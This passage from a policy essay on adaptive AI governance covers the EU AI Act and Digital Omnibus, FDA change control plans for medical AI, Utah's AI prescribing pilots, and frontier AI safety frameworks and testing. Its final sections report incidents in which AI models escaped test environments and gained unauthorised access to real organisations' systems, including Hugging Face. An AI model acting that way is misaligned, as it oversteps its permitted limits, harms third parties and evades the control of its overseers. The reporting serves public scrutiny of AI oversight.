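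Schrepel proposes that makers of high-risk systems give national authorities a live feed of error rates, incidents and effects on different groups. This would suit CV-sorting software, where unfairness shows up in the pattern of decisions. It would help less with general-purpose models, because a dangerous capability may show up in a laboratory test long before it appears in ordinary use, and there is no obvious single number to transmit.

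The study's main limitation is that it scores what laws provide for, not what officials do. The AI Act gets credit for its yearly review even though the Commission delivered the first one nine months late. Schrepel's proposed reforms would address part of this problem. A review would start automatically when a numerical indicator was crossed, and a group of member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population could also start one. Governments that wanted a new compute threshold could then have done more than urge the Commission to act, although a compulsory review might still have changed nothing.

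### The Digital Omnibus

The National Law Review called the Omnibus the EU's "first substantive amendment to the AI Act". The European Commission published the original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws. They reached a deal in May. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

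The final text made these main changes:

- Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.
- Machinery leaves the main high-risk regime, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery.
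- From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Makers of general image tools break the ban if such output is foreseeable and they lack reasonable safeguards.
- Companies must support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.
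- The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises and impose fines.

The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment systems. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards help companies turn these into concrete procedures. Member states were also behind schedule. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a parliamentary briefing's finding that only eight governments had told the Commission about their official contact point by March 2026, seven months after the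 deadline.

The negotiators also changed how the start date is set. The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law sets fixed dates, which gives companies certainty. But the duties on hiring software will now wait until December 2027 even if the standards, whose absence justified the delay, are ready well before then.

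The postponement will have effects after 2027 because the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly. A company that launches a CV-sorting system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. The exemption was in the original Act, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring systems within it, so the law will entrench more systems that never have to meet the duties.

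### Evidence or pressure

The Commission argues that it watched the law being put into practice, found that companies lacked the support they needed, and adjusted the timetable. Adaptive governance is supposed to work this way. Without a standard, a maker of CV-sorting software has to guess which accuracy tests would satisfy an inspector. Enforcing the duties anyway would have favoured companies with large legal departments.

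But the evidence concerned the EU's own preparations, not AI. European institutions had failed to get the standards and national authorities ready on time. Nobody had found that hiring software was less likely to discriminate than legislators had feared, and nobody could have learned whether the high-risk duties worked, because they had never applied.

Companies had also pressed for a postponement in an open letter. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, describe demands from the US government and large technology companies to weaken European rules, along with a growing belief in Europe that regulation had gone too far. They think this belief is sometimes reasonable and see it reflected in the Commission's Omnibus proposals. Supporters of their project included Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators, but the paper advises scepticism when large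 incumbents want deregulation and smaller firms oppose it.

The EU kept the general-purpose chapter's duties, which weigh heavily on American companies, let enforcement begin on schedule, and gave the AI Office more power over systems built on those companies' models. If it had simply been giving in to them, it would probably have started by weakening that chapter. Missing standards justified some delay elsewhere, but they do not explain why the delayed duties must wait for a fixed date even if the standards arrive early, or why systems launched during the delay should be exempt indefinitely. Pressure to reduce burdens on business more likely explains those choices.

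The new ban on sexual deepfakes looks more like a response to evidence of harm. The Omnibus cites the widespread use of "nudification" apps and refers to the Commission's duty to review the list of bans. But lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the ban in March 2026, before the Commission had finished its review. That month, the Commission told a member of the Parliament that the existing bans did not cover such images. The new ban applied less than nine months later. The harm was visible to anybody, like the dust that cars threw up in 1905, and few companies wanted to defend it in public, which must have helped.

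### The feedback delay for general-purpose models

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes the draft Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council adopt the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus |
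| 20 May 2026 | Council receives the first yearly review |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfakes applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems due to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in products due to apply |

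If we count from ChatGPT's release, detection took almost no time, because everybody noticed it. The decision stage lasted 20 months, until the Act entered into force. Companies then had 12 months before the duties applied and another 12 before the Commission could enforce them. The duties therefore became binding after 32 months and enforceable after 44. If use of a technology doubled every nine months, it would grow about 12-fold in 32 months and 30-fold in 44.

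The count could also reasonably start in mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could already write, translate and produce simple code. That was ten months before the Commission published a draft based on intended purpose. Starting there adds about two and a half years of detection time and brings the delay before a binding duty to just over five years.

Even so, the general-purpose chapter took effect more than two years before the duties on high-risk hiring and credit software are due to begin. Lawmakers added the chapter late, for a technology the draft had not anticipated, whereas the Commission had identified hiring and credit software as high-risk by April 2021. The duties on that software will begin six years and eight months later, if the new date holds. The general-purpose chapter probably came first because it depends on fewer institutions. The Commission enforces it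 directly, and a code of practice takes the place of formal standards, while the high-risk rules need both the standards and authorities in 27 countries.

It is harder to tell whether the chapter has changed what developers do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

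Officials had a reason to move quickly. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. By then, the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

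By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The answers may show whether anything changed, but officials will have trouble checking them. In an open letter, three policy organisations, members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as compute use and test results. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

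## Medical AI, approved in advance to change

The AI Act's duties on AI in medical devices will not apply until August 2028, but US regulators have worked for years on a problem these devices already pose. An agency examines one version of a device and allows its sale. If the device contains AI, the maker will soon want to retrain it, because hospitals buy new scanners and better data become available. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that software that keeps learning could diverge from the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. The safety evidence would then describe an older version than the one in use.

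Without a special arrangement, the maker of an AI medical device has to file a new application for each significant change or leave an outdated model in use. This mattered less when such devices were rare. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the FDA had authorised fewer than 100 of them in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

### How a change control plan works

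The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan with its original application, and the agency reviews the two together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the updates listed in it without applying again. The agency therefore completes the decision stage of the feedback delay for those updates before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

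The FDA proposed a framework for such changes in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress provided a legal basis in 2022 with section 515C of the federal law on medical devices, and the agency issued its final guidance on AI in December 2024, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current version of that guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

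*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, lists the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the changes that the company wants to be able to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change, and sets the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

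According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a company still needs a new application if the change is not in the plan, or if the new version cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, so the company has to follow it exactly.

### An example with three updates

Suppose a company sells a tool that marks possible tumours on CT scans of adults' lungs. The FDA approved it for two makes of scanner, and the company expects hospitals to start buying a third. The company's plan allows it to retrain the tool on images from new makes of scanner, for the same purpose and the same kind of patient.

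The protocol requires the company to test each new version on scans that it did not use for training. On the new scanner, the tool must find at least 90 per cent of tumours and correctly clear at least 85 per cent of healthy scans. On the older scanners, neither figure may fall by more than 2 percentage points. The company included this last condition because its impact assessment identified the common danger that a retrained model improves on new images while getting worse on old ones.

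| Proposed update | Test results | Allowed under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the third scanner | Finds 372 of 400 tumours (93%) and clears 528 of 600 healthy scans (88%). On older scanners, detection slips from 94% to 93% and clearance is unchanged | Yes |
| Retrain with a different mix of images | Finds 95% of tumours on the new scanner, but detection on older ones drops from 94% to 90% | No, because it misses a criterion |
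| Have the tool judge whether a tumour is malignant | Accurate in every test | No, because the plan does not list this purpose |

After the second result, the company could retrain the tool and try again. That is reasonable once or twice, but enough attempts will produce a lucky pass. If a version that ought to fail has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts with such versions give the company a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test scans. It also needs enough scans of each type. If only 50 of the tumours came from one of the older scanners, a single extra miss would lower that scanner's score by 2 points.

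The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, has made an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

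These conditions are sensible, but they leave the company to judge whether its own update has passed. A plan also permits updates without obliging the company to retrain a tool that starts to perform badly. And the company has to foresee each change when it first applies. It can predict its own next few updates much better than anyone can predict a technology's effects on society, which is the kind of prediction adaptive governance was meant to avoid.

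### Few plans and little evidence from use

Most AI medical devices do not have a pre-approved plan for changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or about 17 per cent, had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where retraining for a new scanner is an obvious need. The final guidance came out in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

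Researchers know much less about the quality of the plans. The same study examined the public summaries of all 168 devices, with or without a plan, and found that only 77 gave any information on patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and just 26 covered race or ethnicity. Outsiders will often have no baseline for judging whether an update made a device worse for some group of patients.

An updated device can also pass its tests and then do worse in hospitals whose patients or equipment differ from those in the test data, a problem called data drift. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that draft FDA guidance from 2025 covers plans for detecting drift after a device is on sale and for responding to safety problems. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* expects manufacturers to refine their models with real-world data, which someone must collect. There is little published research on how well such monitoring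 works in practice, so the case for the plans still rests mainly on their design.

### Utah's acne service

Utah has gone further by letting AI do work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox in which it can suspend chosen state laws, but not federal law, for one company at a time.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's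 account of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a human.

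To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. This is a good example of planned adaptation because everyone knows in advance what evidence is needed to loosen supervision and who decides.

The feedback delay also grows with each stage. In the first, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it has any effect. In the second, a patient may use the wrong cream for a week before a physician looks at the case. In the third, nine out of ten prescriptions will go unreviewed unless something visibly goes wrong.

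### What a sample can detect

If a fraction p of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no errors at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives an approximation called the rule of three. If there are no errors in n reviews, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect record over the first 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per cent, and a perfect record over all 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent.

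The table gives the chance of finding at least one error, assuming that each patient has one prescription and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The last column covers a year of 10 per cent samples, or 1,200 prescriptions if the service issues 1,000 a month.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | A year of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
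| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 11% |

The stages are thus good at catching an AI that is often wrong but poor at catching one that makes rare but dangerous mistakes. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the service would make about 12 mistakes in that year, and the samples would include only one or two of them. For creams that can irritate the skin, that risk seems acceptable.

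A 95 per cent pass mark is also imprecise when the test covers only 100 patients. If physicians give one verdict per patient, the AI passes with five or fewer disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93 per cent would then pass 29 per cent of the time, while one at exactly 95 per cent would fail 38 per cent of the time. The test would usually keep out clearly inferior systems, since an AI at 90 per cent would pass only 6 per cent of the time.

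Monthly samples are weak at detecting deterioration. Suppose the error rate triples from 1 to 3 per cent after a software update, and the company investigates whenever a month's sample of 100 contains three or more errors. In any given month, this rule would miss the change 42 per cent of the time. Before the update, it would have raised a false alarm about one month in 13. Combining several months' results would reduce both kinds of mistake but delay detection.

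Some errors stay hidden no matter how many cases physicians review. If the AI fails to ask about another medicine the patient takes, a physician who reads only what the AI collected will probably agree with the prescription. That agreement shows only that the physician would make the same decision with the same information, not that the decision was right.

### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, running since January 2026, covers riskier medicines. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs at $4 per renewal. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists drugs for which a mistake can be fatal, including blood thinners such as apixaban and the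 heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians each |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus side effects and cases passed to humans |
| Conditions for loosening supervision | Patient numbers, with no pass mark | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, state approval |

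Doctronic's reviews cover more patients, as they should given the drugs involved. But if the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 29 per cent chance that reviews of the first 1,250 patients would find no such errors. The contract also requires the company to report measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but it doesn't state how high that rate has to be before supervision loosens, so in this respect Doctronic's rule is weaker than the other service's even though its drugs are more dangerous.

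The state may since have tightened the arrangement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines. The contract's drug list has at least nine categories, so if those are the groups, physicians would have to review more than 2,000 requests in advance instead of 250.

### What the renewal results show

The first results covered five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. They also judged that 31 per cent of the cases the AI had referred did not need a human.

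Out of every 100 requests, the AI was ready to renew six or seven that a physician would have held back, and it referred about nine that it could have handled. The first figure is the worrying one. A physician who wanted another blood test had not necessarily found a harmful error, but 91 per cent agreement would still have fallen short of Nolla's pass mark. Physicians were still reviewing every case at that stage, so they could stop these renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

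Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the physicians worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. Doctronic has since claimed 97 per cent agreement and no adverse events. The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Clinicians flagged 13 of the renewals they reviewed for safety concerns, with both reviewing physicians disagreeing with the AI. It is impossible to calculate an error rate without the number reviewed, but the flagged cases show why an independent check was worth having.

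The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had good information early on. About three months in, its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded two monthly reports from the company and no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, though the Office thought the risk to typical users was low. It also acknowledged having no robust evidence of benefits yet.

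### Who can stop or change a pilot

Utah's Office can act much faster than most regulators because it does not have to spend years writing a rule when it decides that something is wrong. It can end Doctronic's contract at any time and for any reason, and its director can approve changes to the safety protocol in writing after consulting the state's licensing division.

But doctors had little part in those decisions. The head of the medical licensing board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news (Perrone, 2026). *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the article that quotes him, also reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot is a doctor. On 20 April the board urged the Office to suspend the pilot, but the Office declined, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.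 The board argued that a renewal requires fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or begun taking another drug.

The Office took at least one of the critics' concerns seriously. In May it published a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' health records. But in August researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents did not show that the AI had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Since missing laboratory results were one reason physicians disagreed with the AI, access to records looks like the most useful thing to fix.

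Utah seems to have learned from its first contract, with Doctronic, when it wrote its second, with Nolla. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require patients to go to arbitration, according to the researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The Nolla contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical or medical harm from the AI. It also starts the 12-month trial when the service opens to customers. Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed in October 2025, so more than two months passed before it had any patients. Utah made these changes within about a year, but they apply to Nolla and leave Doctronic's contract as it was.

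Neither the stages nor the monthly samples deal properly with software updates. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an AI system after people have accepted it, with less scrutiny than at the start. Doctronic's contract provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training, but doesn't require physicians to resume reviewing every case when the AI changes. The results from the first 250 patients show only how well one version worked. Utah could borrow from the FDA by listing the updates Doctronic may make and the tests they must pass, and restarting the full review for any other update.

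### What sandboxes have achieved elsewhere

The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs for financial companies. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used the companies' different entry dates to make it easier to separate the sandbox's effect from general trends. Companies that entered raised 15 per cent more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. An earlier version of the paper adds that advice from FCA staff seemed to help most where the chief executive had no experience of financial regulation.

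Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), however, found no evidence that companies gained significant momentum after taking part in the sandbox. They found some evidence that it selects better companies, so part of the participants' apparent success may reflect the FCA's choice of whom to admit. But after one start-up took part, more companies entered the same industry and other start-ups in it raised more money. The sandbox may therefore have helped the wider industry more than the participants, perhaps by showing investors that the regulator would tolerate a new kind of business.

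Both studies measured commercial outcomes. Investment matters to a government that wants innovation, but it doesn't show whether customers lost less money or whether the FCA wrote better rules. A sandbox that relaxed important protections could also attract investors. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* offers a little evidence of safer conduct. In it, one company credits its continuous dialogue with the regulator for more rigorous policies and processes, though it had an obvious reason to speak well of the FCA.

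Utah is better placed to find out whether a sandbox protects people, because it is collecting data on patients. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, and file a final report on harm and legal action within 30 days of the pilot's end. But the contract does not require anyone to compare the health of Doctronic's patients with that of similar people who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor. Doctors also make mistakes, and some patients who cannot get an appointment stop taking their medicine. Without that comparison, Utah could count the people the AI harmed but not tell whether patients would have been safer without it.

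## Frontier AI, tested and reported on as it is built

Utah's officials decide how closely physicians must check an AI's prescriptions, but for frontier AI, the companies that build the models make most of the comparable decisions. They test each model, compare the results with thresholds they set beforehand, and are supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back if it crosses one. They also report some failures to governments and let outsiders review some of their conclusions. Much of this happens while a model is still in development, so it comes closer to real-time governance than nanomaterial registers or the AI Act's reviews do.

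Companies set out their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not have adequate protections ready before its models reached the next level.

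This approach is sensible while little is known about a technology, because it doesn't depend on predicting when a dangerous ability will appear or which model will have it. But someone still has to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

### From a test result to a restricted release

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model counted as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was then to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

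In August 2026, the company had to apply this threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released:

1. Over several days, internal tests and expert assessments showed that Astra was much better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks.
2. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).
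3. It paused some internal work on the model, tightened security and postponed the wider release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports. It also planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations.
4. On 18 August, it described its new safeguards in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. They included wider monitoring of its models, which added about 20 per cent to computing costs according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
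5. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's strongest cyber functions, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

The restricted release was announced only 25 days after the problem was. The EU took 32 months from the release of ChatGPT to put binding duties on such models into effect. OpenAI also acted because it could not rule out a danger, whereas US agencies usually need strong evidence of a danger before they can issue a rule. The threshold also changed what the developer did, while few of the nanotechnology measures had such an effect.

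However, OpenAI did less than the 2025 text called for, since it paused only some of the work on Astra. The company could reply that it had only preliminary evidence that the model was Critical. It was also rewriting the framework while still deciding what to do with Astra, though there were good reasons for a rewrite after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Still, OpenAI itself decided how much work to pause, how to change the framework and when the model was ready.

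### Government testers

In 2023 Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its most instructive result came from an exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as they usually did, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

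AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026 and no longer allows internet access by default. Outside testing uncovered a problem and made it public, but it also caused the harm, so testers of powerful models need their own rules.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It signed its first testing agreements, both voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The two governments set up their institutes without the power to block a release, so a company that dislikes a result can, at least in principle, release the model anyway.

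### Which duties bind

The most important American law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

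SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company and, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, sets no particular standards. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But once a large developer has published its framework, the state can penalise it for not complying, so its voluntary commitments become legal duties, at least until it changes them.

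The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic's critics attribute $500 billion in computing deals to the company, which is 500,000 times as much. A $1 million fine will not deter a large developer, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

From January 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to advise each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature must pass any change, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act.

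New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The Accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the White House published some, with SpaceX, the owner of xAI, in xAI's place. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

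| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published plan with dates for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for those safeguards and, as an aim only, a compliance review by independent board members |

Most companies stayed out of the voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials, but participation is less of a problem for the Accord, because six of the most important companies have signed. Its weakness is its content, because the minimum standards are internal and, as Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor who reports in 2028 and still meet every deadline. The deadlines are still useful, because by February anyone will be able to see which companies have missed one. The White House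 has also considered giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

As of December 2026, SB 53 legally binds frontier developers, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models also bind those that sell in Europe. The Accord, the testing institutes' work and the thresholds depend on the companies' consent, except where a company has included a threshold in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

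### How long a test stays useful

A threshold works only if somebody can measure whether a model has crossed it. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar game-like puzzles, shows how quickly a measurement can become outdated. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

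Converting these scores into odds gives a rough idea of how long the test stays useful. A score of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, and 79 per cent means odds of about 3.8 to 1, so the odds rose roughly 370-fold in eight months, or slightly more than one doubling a month. A test distinguishes best between models that score between 10 and 90 per cent. Going from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds by 81, which takes a little over six doublings. At this pace, ARC-AGI-3 would be informative for only about six months, and an authority that replaced its tests once a year would have no useful test for about half the time.

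This is an estimate from two scores on one test, and other tests will stay useful for longer. Scores also depend on how the testers set up the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A rule for models scoring above 90 per cent would have covered Astra only if it was tested on the adapted setup, and the rule's drafters might never have thought to specify which setup to use.

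ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but tests that do are running into the same problem. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for METR to find one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to support this, including information from Anthropic.

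METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, relying mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. As tests become less informative, outside assessors depend more on the judgement of the developers they are assessing.

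In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that much of the current talk about auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. The auditors whom the six companies must hire by 31 December have no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use, and the minimum standards are not due until a month later. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of the underlying evidence, so that researchers can develop standards from it.

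### Failures that companies find late

Incident reports can be useful even when tests have become too easy for the models, but someone has to notice the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In August, staff gathering material to share with METR found records that the search had missed, along with a fourth case dating from January.

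Detection therefore took about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Outside review helped before the reviewers had read anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the files for them.

A similar delay affected one of the company's safeguards. A security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen for chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it made its earlier assessment, and later revised its rating of that risk.

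SB 53 would not necessarily have made anyone find these problems sooner. Its 15-day deadline for reporting starts at discovery, so a company that searches its records carelessly has more time than one that searches them well. The law also counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that breaks into another company's computers could fall outside that definition.

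### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. In the August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

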